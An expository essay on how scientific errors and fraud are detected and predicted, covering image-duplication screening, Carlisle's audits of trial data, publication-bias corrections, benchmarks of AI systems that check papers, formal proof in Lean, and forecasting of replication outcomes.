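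In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) report searching 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these had features that suggested deliberate manipulation.

Software does the same job by finding distinctive points in each image. It describes the area around each point in numbers that barely change when someone rotates or resizes the picture, then searches for matching groups of points. It can compare a new figure with millions of published ones, which no person could do. Several publishers now screen submissions with commercial services such as ImageTwin and Proofig.

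A duplicated image shows that a figure is wrong, but not whether the finding is wrong. Researchers screened 960 papers from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, first by eye and then with software. Becker's Hospital Review's *Roughly 35,000 science papers with inappropriate image duplication at risk for retraction* reports that 59 of them (6.1%) contained inappropriate duplications. The journal corrected 42 and retracted five. Authors who still have the right image can often replace the wrong one without changing the conclusion, but readers don't have access to the authors' files.

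### Images made by AI

Checks for duplication catch a forged image only if the forger reused a picture, and an image generator makes a new one each time. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, built a generator for western blots and showed 75 of its images to three experts, two of them molecular biologists. The experts failed to identify 81% as synthetic.

Software did no better. Shao and colleagues tried six general detectors of AI-generated images on 360 synthetic blots that they had first checked for plausibility. The best detector flagged 19% of the synthetic blots but 34% of genuine blots cropped from laboratory photographs. In a small trial, ImageTwin and Proofig flagged none of the synthetic blots.

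Proofig claims on its website to detect 97.7% of AI-generated western blots while wrongly flagging 0.002% of real ones. Those rates may be accurate but not hold for images from other generators, because detectors tend to learn the traces left by particular generators. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained nine detectors on scientific figures made with Google's Nano Banana Pro. On average the detectors recognised 83% of new figures from that generator, but only 49% of those from OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. When trained on OpenAI's figures instead, they recognised 88% of those and 26% of Google's.

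The best detector trained on both generators reached 96% accuracy, but this fell to about 71% after ordinary JPEG compression. In *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (Times Higher Education), Elisabeth Bik says that compression has usually removed the fine detail by the time an image is published. An editor who can demand the original file therefore has a better chance of detecting a fake than a reader who sees only the paper.

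### Carlisle's audits of clinical trials

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Devon, developed a test that uses the table of patients' characteristics near the start of most trial reports. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so before treatment the groups should differ only by chance in characteristics such as age and weight. The p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A p-value above 0.9 means the groups are very alike, and eight unrelated characteristics would all have p-values that high by chance in only one in 100 million trials.

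In 2017 Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 published trials. More than 80 had extreme p-values, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. An extreme value does not prove fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used the test to screen its own trials, which led it to investigate and retract PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. PREDIMED's p-value was below 10⁻²¹, but the cause was a fault in how some participants had been assigned to diets, not invented data.

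Carlisle was also an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, where he could ask authors for unpublished data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes his checks on 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. He found false data in 67 of these trials (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%).

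He used "false data" to mean copied figures or tables, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone had intended to deceive. He called 43 of the trials "zombies" because he thought their false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, while a typical paper gives about ten averages for the patients' characteristics. Carlisle could rarely tell whether any single value was true, but he could look for patterns. He coloured cells by value, sorted the rows in different ways and compared sequences of digits. In a spreadsheet of 536 rows, he found copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another, the numbers in one group repeated in sequence, and the authors said that a medical student had made them up.

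Summary figures can occasionally be as revealing as a spreadsheet of individual patient data. One paper reported 32 rates, such as 26 of 100 patients with no nausea and 66 of 100 who needed one dose of a painkiller, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the chance of 32 even counts would be about one in four billion. But Carlisle identified only three zombie trials without a spreadsheet.

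### How selective requests affect the comparison

The 44% and the 2% are not directly comparable, because Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask for spreadsheets. Until March 2019 he asked only when a trial already looked suspicious. He got 16 spreadsheets and found false data in eight. After that the journal routinely asked for the data behind papers from the seven countries that submitted the most: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted, according to Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*.

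A fairer comparison counts every trial, with or without a spreadsheet, before and after the policy changed. Carlisle's counts for each country make this possible. (They add up to 75 trials with false data instead of the 73 in his text, too small a difference to matter here.)

| Trials submitted | Spreadsheets seen | False data found |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, before | 13 of 184 | 12 (7%) |
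| Seven countries, after | 108 of 126 | 50 (40%) |
| Other countries, before | 3 of 130 | 1 (1%) |
| Other countries, after | 29 of 86 | 12 (14%) |

The share of trials from the seven countries that contained false data probably did not rise sixfold within a year or two. If it was about the same in the earlier trials as in the later ones, Carlisle had been detecting roughly one in six of the trials with false data, even though he was looking for them and could request data when he became suspicious. Selective requests therefore do not explain away the main result, that most false data cannot be detected from a summary.

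They do make 44% a poor estimate for trials in general. Most of the spreadsheets came from seven countries. After the policy changed, Carlisle classed 34 of the 108 trials with spreadsheets from those countries as zombies, but only one of the 29 from elsewhere. The 29 may have been better than average because editors had already provisionally accepted most or all of them. Carlisle also made the judgements alone, knowing where each trial came from, and he wonders whether his expectations made him find more false data in trials from China and Egypt. But he knows he missed some false data, because he sometimes found it on a second or third look.

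Carlisle's own test of baseline characteristics would have missed 61 (84%) of the 73 trials with false data, because their p-values were above 0.01. The test flagged 25 trials in all, and Carlisle found no false data in 13 of them, though he did not have spreadsheets for all 13. A journal that asked for data only after a paper had failed the test would therefore miss most false data.

Bramley and colleagues looked for other signs in 209 of the trials, those submitted after the policy changed. The journal had judged 35 of them "problematic", their term for zombies, and had patient data for all 35. Authors had registered 94% of the problematic trials in advance, compared with 93% of the others. A standard risk-of-bias tool rated 34% of the problematic trials as high risk, compared with 44% of trials with less serious faults. Each problematic trial took place at a single centre, and they tended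 to have fewer authors, but Bramley and colleagues could not reliably tell them apart from the rest by any feature of the manuscript. Six contained plagiarised material, which a reader might have found by comparing papers.

At least 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 zombies, appeared in print after being rejected. Their readers would usually have had no patient data to examine, since 84% of the manuscripts that Bramley and colleagues studied did not offer to share any.

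Journals can get the data much more easily than readers can. Bramley (2025) reports in *Ask, and it shall be given you* that when *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 submitted trials, researchers supplied them for 59 (87%). In six trials, the researchers found errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, before anyone at the journal had pointed one out.

### Correcting for unpublished results

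The tests described so far all look for something wrong in a particular paper. Publication bias can mislead readers even when every paper is accurate, so statisticians have developed methods to examine a whole set of studies and try to estimate how the missing ones would have changed the overall result.

An excess-significance test compares the number of significant results that studies report with the number expected from their statistical power. The candidate-gene literature would fail it badly, with 45 significant results where about eight were plausible. The test can show that results are missing or exaggerated, but not which of the published ones are false.

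P-curve, the method that Simmons and Simonsohn used on power posing, uses only the significant p-values (those below 0.05). If there is no effect, 20% of them should fall below 0.01, compared with about 74% if the effect is real and the studies have 80% power. Researchers can therefore estimate the studies' power from the steepness of the distribution and, with the sample sizes, the size of the effect. Like Jager and Leek's method, p-curve can make false findings look true when researchers report the smallest of several p-values.

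A selection model uses the non-significant results too. Suppose that 20 equally large studies of a treatment have appeared. Fifteen are significant, with an average d of 0.6, and five are not, with an average of 0.1. The simple average is 0.48. Now suppose that a significant result is five times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. Each of the five published failures then stands for five that the researchers obtained, so the full set would contain 15 successes and 25 failures:

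(15 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.29

The corrected effect is 40% smaller than the simple average. In practice nobody knows the ratio is five, so the model estimates it from the published results, for instance from a sudden drop in their number just above p = 0.05. With only a few studies, this estimate can be badly wrong. The correction also assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant, not on how large the effect is.

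The smallest studies in a biased literature exaggerate effects the most. Another method, PET, fits a line to this trend and extends it to an imaginary study with no random error.

These methods can disagree about the same studies. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a set of studies on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. PET put the effect close to zero, while a selection model put it at 0.33. A researcher who could choose between the methods after seeing both results would have a new kind of analytic flexibility. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes a newer approach that averages over many models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. It also cites advice to use selection models to see how much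 the answer changes under different assumptions, instead of relying on a single corrected figure.

Tests for publication bias also produce false positives. Registered replications should show no such bias, because researchers commit to reporting them whatever the result. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) examined 27 sets of these replications and found moderate evidence of bias in three.

### Comparing meta-analyses with large replications

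The best check on the corrections is to compare them with new data that nobody has selected. In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson found 15 psychology topics with both a published meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication by several laboratories. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) summarises their results. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication in 12 of the 15 cases, and on average its estimate was nearly three times as large. Kvarven and colleagues then applied PET (in a version called PET-PEESE), a selection model, and trim-and-fill, an older method that adds imaginary studies until small and large effects are balanced. None of the three brought the meta-analyses meaningfully closer to the replications.

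Trim-and-fill's failure is the least surprising. Data Colada, a blog by the creators of p-curve, reports simulations in which trim-and-fill generally failed to remove existing publication bias. The blog also notes that the method can "correct" for bias that isn't there.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, argue that the methods may not be at fault, because publication bias may explain only part of the gap. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses under the most extreme assumption, that every significant result in the expected direction was there only because of publication bias, so they discarded those results and averaged the rest. In the example above, this would leave only the five failures and an effect of 0.1. The average effect in the 13 meta-analyses fell from 0.39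 to 0.17, but in eight of them the effect was still larger than in the corresponding replication.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining gap comes from real differences between the studies. One of the 15 topics was whether imagining a conversation with someone from another group makes people more willing to have a real one. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites also used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Researchers who design a study for one population may choose materials that work well there, and a standard protocol loses that advantage.

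In a different experiment, on how people learn categories, Lewis and a colleague first got an effect of 0.17, where the original study had reported 1.49. After they removed several small differences from the original method, the effect rose to 0.71. Such details can matter a great deal, though the effect in even the closest replication was less than half the published one.

The extreme correction may also be too weak. It assumes that the non-significant results are a fair sample of all the non-significant results researchers obtained. If researchers were more willing to publish a result that just missed significance than one near zero, the results left in the calculation would still exaggerate the effect. The comparison can't separate this explanation from real differences between the studies.

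Across the 15 topics, effects that were larger in the meta-analyses tended to be larger in the replications (correlation 0.72). The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted to these pairs predicts that a d of 0.5 in a meta-analysis will be about 0.22 in a replication. With so few topics, the line is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that someone who has only the literature can trust the ranking of effects across meta-analyses more than their sizes.

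### Errors that pass every test

An honest experiment with a hidden flaw can pass all these tests. The laboratories that studied MDA-MB-435 as a breast cancer line could have reported every average and p-value correctly, published only original images and shared complete spreadsheets. P-curve would correctly indicate a real effect in their combined results, but that effect would not be in breast cancer.

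Careful fabrication can also pass these tests. A forger could write a short program that draws each patient's age, weight and outcome from realistic distributions and adds a benefit for the treated group. The averages would pass GRIM and the p-values would match because the program calculated both from a complete dataset. The two groups would differ at the start about as much as expected by chance, since the program assigned patients at random. The spreadsheet would contain no copied blocks. Carlisle's 44% therefore leaves out any trials fabricated this carefully.

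Someone would have to examine the hospital's records to find out whether such patients existed. *Anaesthesia* could not do that, and Carlisle reports that the journal had great difficulty persuading universities and other employers to investigate, even when authors had no credible explanation for their data.

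## AI systems that check papers for errors

GRIM and statcheck each look for one kind of inconsistency among reported numbers. A language model can read the whole paper and look for any kind of mistake, such as a wrong step in a proof or a table that doesn't match the text. Researchers score these systems on recall, the share of errors a system finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. They use both measures because a system that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but very low precision.

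### Errors that authors had admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The researchers found the errors in withdrawal notices and public comments, and kept only those the papers' authors had acknowledged. Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. Over eight runs on the same papers, the models rarely found the same error twice.

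In June 2026, a Google team used 29 of SPOT's errors in a new test, all of them mistakes in equations or proofs. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that a single call to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while the Paper Assistant Tool, which makes many calls to the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

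The tool first divides a paper into segments, each a set of pages on one theme, and gives the harder segments more computing time. Separate agents then check each segment, with the full paper available for context. Another agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch theorems or papers that the checkers invented.

Asking a model many times would also find more errors, but the attempts might all concentrate on the same pages, and false alarms would accumulate. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems per attempt and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten attempts, a person would have to check about 100 items to find one critical error. More computing time per segment also lets the tool test claims that a model accepts when called only once. For one paper, it constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main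 theorem.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. The lower figure covers all 91 errors, including 27 duplicated or manipulated images, none of which o3 found in four attempts. o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts, which is a fairer comparison for a tool that makes many calls. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more generously, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error, whereas they say SPOT's grader required matching keywords. The papers appeared in 2024 or later, so a 2026 model may have seen them, or their retraction notices, in training. The tool was tested on only 29 errors, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 97%.

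Some of the improvement is probably real. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model from the same company, found 36.4% of SPOT's equation and proof errors in four attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in one attempt, though with the easier grading.

Both tests cover only errors that are visible in the paper and that somebody had already noticed. Son and colleagues kept only errors that a reader could detect without outside data, code or other papers. Only three of those 91 errors concerned mislabelled or incorrect materials.

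### How many warnings are right

Jayaram and colleagues do not report the tool's precision on the 29 errors, but they surveyed authors who had used an earlier version before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. Of those who replied, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said the tool's comments were mostly or entirely factual.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured precision more directly in *To Err Is Human*. They used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal, with one call to list mistakes and another to discard false alarms. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the reported mistakes themselves and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

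Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typing error in a formula. The team judged 86 to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. So about 27% of the warnings identified a substantive mistake. The share would probably be lower in ordinary papers, because the team chose papers in which the system had already reported at least one potentially substantive mistake.

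On SPOT, o3's precision was 6.1%, far lower than Bianchi and colleagues found for GPT-5, although o3 also gave only about four warnings per paper. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. Son and colleagues counted every warning not on their list of errors as a false alarm, while Bianchi and colleagues accepted any genuine mistake, however small. Son and colleagues argue from case studies with experts that the models were very unlikely to have found genuine errors missing from the list. Bianchi and colleagues' results make that harder to believe, at least for minor errors, although GPT-5 is also a stronger model than o3.

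### Checking a million papers

Precision matters more as the number of papers grows. Suppose a system checks a million papers, of which 20,000 (2%) contain an error that overturns the main conclusion, and it finds 90% of those errors. The table shows how the results change with the share of sound papers it wrongly flags.

| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Flawed papers found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
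|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| 50% | 18,000 | 490,000 | 4% |
| 90% | 18,000 | 882,000 | 2% |

Recall is the same in every row. At an hour per flag, an expert would need about 60 years of full-time work to examine the flags in the 10% row. A second check that discarded 90% of the false alarms and only 10% of the correct flags would leave 16,200 correct flags and 9,800 false ones, raising precision from 16% to 62%. But if both checks use the same model, the second may make the same mistakes as the first and so confirm them.

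In the bottom row, the system flags sound and flawed papers equally often, so its flags don't help tell them apart. Some models have come close to this. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three openly available models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, with instructions to leave out anything uncertain. Depending on the model and the journal, the answer was yes for 58% to 100% of the articles that got a clear answer. The rate varied much more between models than between journals. Thelwall looked at some of the claims, from 30 articles, and found that a few were wrong, others were correct but trivial, and only two articles had a plausible serious problem.

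Stronger models can be much more selective, but they sometimes have lower recall. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than the older GPT-5.2 (94% against 89%) but lower recall (27% against 32%).

The best choice of model depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In *SciReview*, a test in which experts insert conceptual errors into research texts, GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, at 62%, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that gave no credit for any attempt with a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45% under that rule. An author checking a draft might prefer GPT-5.4, since a mistaken objection is quick to dismiss, while someone screening a million papers might prefer Gemini.

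### Planted errors and newer models

Many researchers measure recall, the share of errors a system finds, by planting errors in papers, because nobody knows all the errors in a real paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each undermining a central claim, into machine-learning papers. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, included the faulty passage among its top ten candidates 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2%.

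More recent systems do better on similar tests. According to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by recalculating the figures. The weakest systems, which used openly available models, found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors.

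*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes another such test, with 100 errors planted in ten papers. It also cites similar work at the University of Chicago, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. Tests like these can measure what share of the planted errors a system finds (recall), but not what share of its warnings are correct (precision), because some of the other warnings may point to real errors already in the papers.

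Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who changes one equation in a sound paper leaves the rest contradicting it, whereas an author who misunderstands a method may apply the mistake consistently throughout. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

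A retraction is the easiest warning to use, because someone has already found the problem. But language models learn from old copies of papers as well as retraction notices. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, an open collection of research papers used to train models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimates that the collection contains about a third of them.

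Thelwall tested whether three models could recognise retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. He used 161 that had attracted a lot of public attention, which should have made the retractions easy to learn about. The models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and even then their explanations were usually wrong. One model correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but gave data fabrication as the reason, which the official notice does not mention.

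The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When given the full text of articles that had not been retracted, they claimed a retraction in only 0.11% of their answers. They therefore had some information about retractions, but it was very incomplete. Thelwall tested them without internet access, and a system that can search a database of retractions should do much better. But like the register of misidentified cell lines, such a database would include only problems that someone has already reported.

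### Reanalysing the original data

A model that has a study's data can also repeat the analysis. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested this on 76 of the 100 studies that Aczel's team had given to human analysts. Claude Opus 4.7 received each paper, its data and the claim to test, but not the original code. It wrote and ran its own analysis five times. The majority verdict across the five runs matched the original conclusion for 96% of the 69 studies with usable results, compared with 74% for the human analysts.

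The 74% comes from individual reanalyses of all 100 studies, while the model's figure combines five runs on 69 of them. The human figure for those 69 studies was 81%.

Agreement with the original conclusions does not establish that the model was accurate, because a program that printed "supports the claim" for every study would have scored 100%. The model had read each paper's conclusion before it began, and may also have seen the paper in training. The human analysts had the papers too, but they disagreed with the original conclusions more often. If their disagreements were reasonable, a model that almost always agrees is missing something they noticed.

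The model's effect sizes suggest that it was not simply copying the published ones. It came within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d in only 41% of studies, and the correlation between its effect sizes and the published ones was 0.10, although a few very inaccurate estimates could explain such a low correlation. Even when a model does its own calculation, the paper can still bias its choice of analysis, or its interpretation of an unclear result, toward the published finding.

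Researchers could test whether a model analyses data accurately or defers to the paper by giving it the original paper with data altered to remove the effect, and seeing whether it reports the change. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to try alternative analyses of finance papers. It reports having no test to tell whether an agent was remembering a paper or analysing it independently.

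Models can also be too critical when asked to look for weaknesses. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol examined 579 findings that had passed a reproducibility check and flagged 55 as depending heavily on a choice of analysis. A co-author with medical expertise studied ten of the flagged cases in depth. In nine, the alternative analysis was less defensible than the original or only slightly qualified the conclusion. The tenth needed further review.

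It is unclear how much people gain from working with these systems. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce social science results. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT 37%. The 37% is probably out of date, since Opus 4.7 produced usable analyses for 69 of 76 studies with no human help. But the assisted teams found fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI, possibly because they trusted the assistant and checked less themselves.

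### What formal proof can settle in mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical argument completely, because a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to establish its conclusion. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote the proof in 24 days in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

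The work exposed errors in the published articles, most of them minor, such as typing errors or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published argument were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

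The faulty assertion had been in print for 40 years, and no experiment was needed to find it. Such mistakes are common even in mathematics. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists dozens of examples. It also includes a count by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who looked at 51 reviews by the mathematician George Bergman and judged that Bergman had found an error in a third of the papers.

A reader still has to confirm that the computer checked the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A subtler mistake could produce a valid proof of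 a different theorem. The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which a mathematician can check without new data.

### Why laboratory claims differ

A laboratory paper describes evidence that exists outside the paper. If one of the papers on MDA-MB-435 were written in a formal language, a computer could confirm that the numbers show a drug slowing the growth of the cells. It could also confirm that the drug slows the growth of breast cancer cells, but only by assuming that these cells came from a breast cancer. A better model could check the reasoning more thoroughly, but it would still need a DNA profile to detect that this assumption was false.

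Some measurements can be checked against exact physical laws, which gives something closer to proof. Manoj and colleagues tested such a check on simulated materials data. The values it flagged were almost always wrong, but it caught only about a third of the errors, mainly because many records lacked the other quantities it needed. Most claims in biology and psychology have no comparable law to check them against. When a paper in those fields passes every check, a reader can still use its sample size, methods and subject to estimate how likely the finding is to replicate.

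## Predicting from the paper alone which findings will replicate

The most direct test of whether analysis can replace new experiments is to have forecasters predict replication results from the original papers, and then run the replications. The forecasters can use anything that affects the odds, such as a small sample, a barely significant p-value or a hypothesis that sounds unlikely, without having to find out what is wrong with a paper.

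### Markets and structured groups

In a prediction market on replication, people trade shares that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating should buy below 70 cents and sell above it. This trading moves the price towards a probability that combines what the traders know, with more weight on those who stake more.

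Some forecasts come from structured group discussion. The repliCATS project, one of two teams that collected human forecasts for SCORE, used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant reads the paper and privately estimates the chance that the claim will replicate. The group then compares estimates and reasons, and everyone privately estimates again. Because people commit to a number before the discussion, the first confident speaker has less influence. A formula then combines the estimates. The project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and uses 38 such formulas.

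The other team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares the two teams' forecasts. The teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but only 37 independent, high-powered replications were available to check them. Replication Markets' forecasts were right for 68% to 76% of these, with a median of 73%, and repliCATS's forecasts were right for 59% to 78%, with a median of 68%.

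The Center for Open Science publicised the best figures, 76% and 78%. These are somewhat flattering, because nobody could have known beforehand which version of the forecasts would do best. With 37 claims, 76% and 78% differ by one claim, and a score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, which is clearly better than guessing, but they still made many mistakes.

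Forecasts of 28 classic findings did less well. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with the average belief in a survey, where the confidence interval included zero. They conclude that people learn much more from running a replication than from forecasting one.

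### SCORE's machine forecasts

DARPA had hoped to automate these judgements, and three teams built systems for SCORE. Synthetic Markets ran prediction markets with bots as traders, while MACROSCORE and A+ analyzed papers in other ways. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well, but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not.

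The systems' design may explain part of this failure. Few replication results existed at the time, so the teams built the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. A system built this way repeats the experts' mistakes and also makes its own.

Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, later compared markets of bots with markets in which people and bots traded together. With a few exceptions, the mixed markets did as well or better. According to a review on PREreview, a site for commenting on preprints, the bots alone priced all 30 test claims between about 0.62 and 0.76, so they predicted that every claim would replicate.

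### Scoring a forecast

Counting forecasts as right or wrong treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table shows four imaginary forecasters who judge the same ten claims, five of which replicate. Each sorts the claims into a more promising five and a less promising five.

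| Forecasts for the two groups | Claims that replicated in each | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | any split | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 4 and 1 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 3 and 2 | 0.24 |
| 90% and 10% | 3 and 2 | 0.33 |

The forecaster in the second row is off by 0.2 on eight claims and by 0.8 on two, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16.

Two different skills determine the score. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, and calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. The last two forecasters sorted the claims equally well, so they have the same resolution. But when the last one said 90%, only 60% of the claims replicated, and this overconfidence made the score worse than that of someone who knew nothing about the claims. In general:

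Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that replicate, and is 0.25 when half do. In the last row, resolution is (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01, and calibration error is (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, so the score is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.33.

Human experts can be badly calibrated too. Scientists gave the cancer biology project's mouse experiments an average 75% chance of success, but none of the completed ones succeeded. Someone who forecast 75% for each would have a Brier score of 0.56. Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't remove optimism they share.

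### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

Before the SCORE results came out, other researchers had reported that machine learning could predict replication. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* questioned this, partly because its writers had found that errors in applying machine learning affected hundreds of papers in over a dozen fields. One such error is letting information about the answers leak into the training data.

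The Center for Open Science set up a stricter test, a public competition with cash prizes called the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training and a set of new claims to score from 0 to 1. For each claim, they got details of the article, the sentence reporting the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models. In the first two rounds, the claims came from SCORE, which had not yet published its replication results, so no model could have had access to them.

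| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

In Round 1 every team would have done better by entering 0.5 for all 132 claims. A preprint also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median AUC of 0.53, so the models were barely better than guessing even at ranking the claims. The teams did beat random numbers, but those are very easy to beat, since they would score about 0.33 on average.

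The organisers then gave teams the Round 1 outcomes to train on. In Round 2, the median AUC rose to 0.66, and the median share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 63%. Resolution and calibration improved. But the Center for Open Science notes that most of the scores for claims that replicated still overlapped with scores for claims that failed. The reported Brier scores use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they slightly overstate accuracy.

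Round 3 used claims from a different source, a project that replicates research on health behaviour. The models still ranked claims fairly well, but they were overconfident about the ones they rated highest. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected a replication rate like that of the earlier rounds, which was up to about 10 percentage points higher. The sample was also small, since the top fifth of 41 claims is only about eight. All 15 teams judged the same claims, so their results are not 15 independent tests.

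The models therefore ranked claims in new material more reliably than they estimated the claims' probabilities. A reader would have the same difficulty in a field where nobody has run replications. Without knowing roughly what share of findings there replicate, the reader would find it hard to tell whether a promising paper has a 60% or an 80% chance of replicating.

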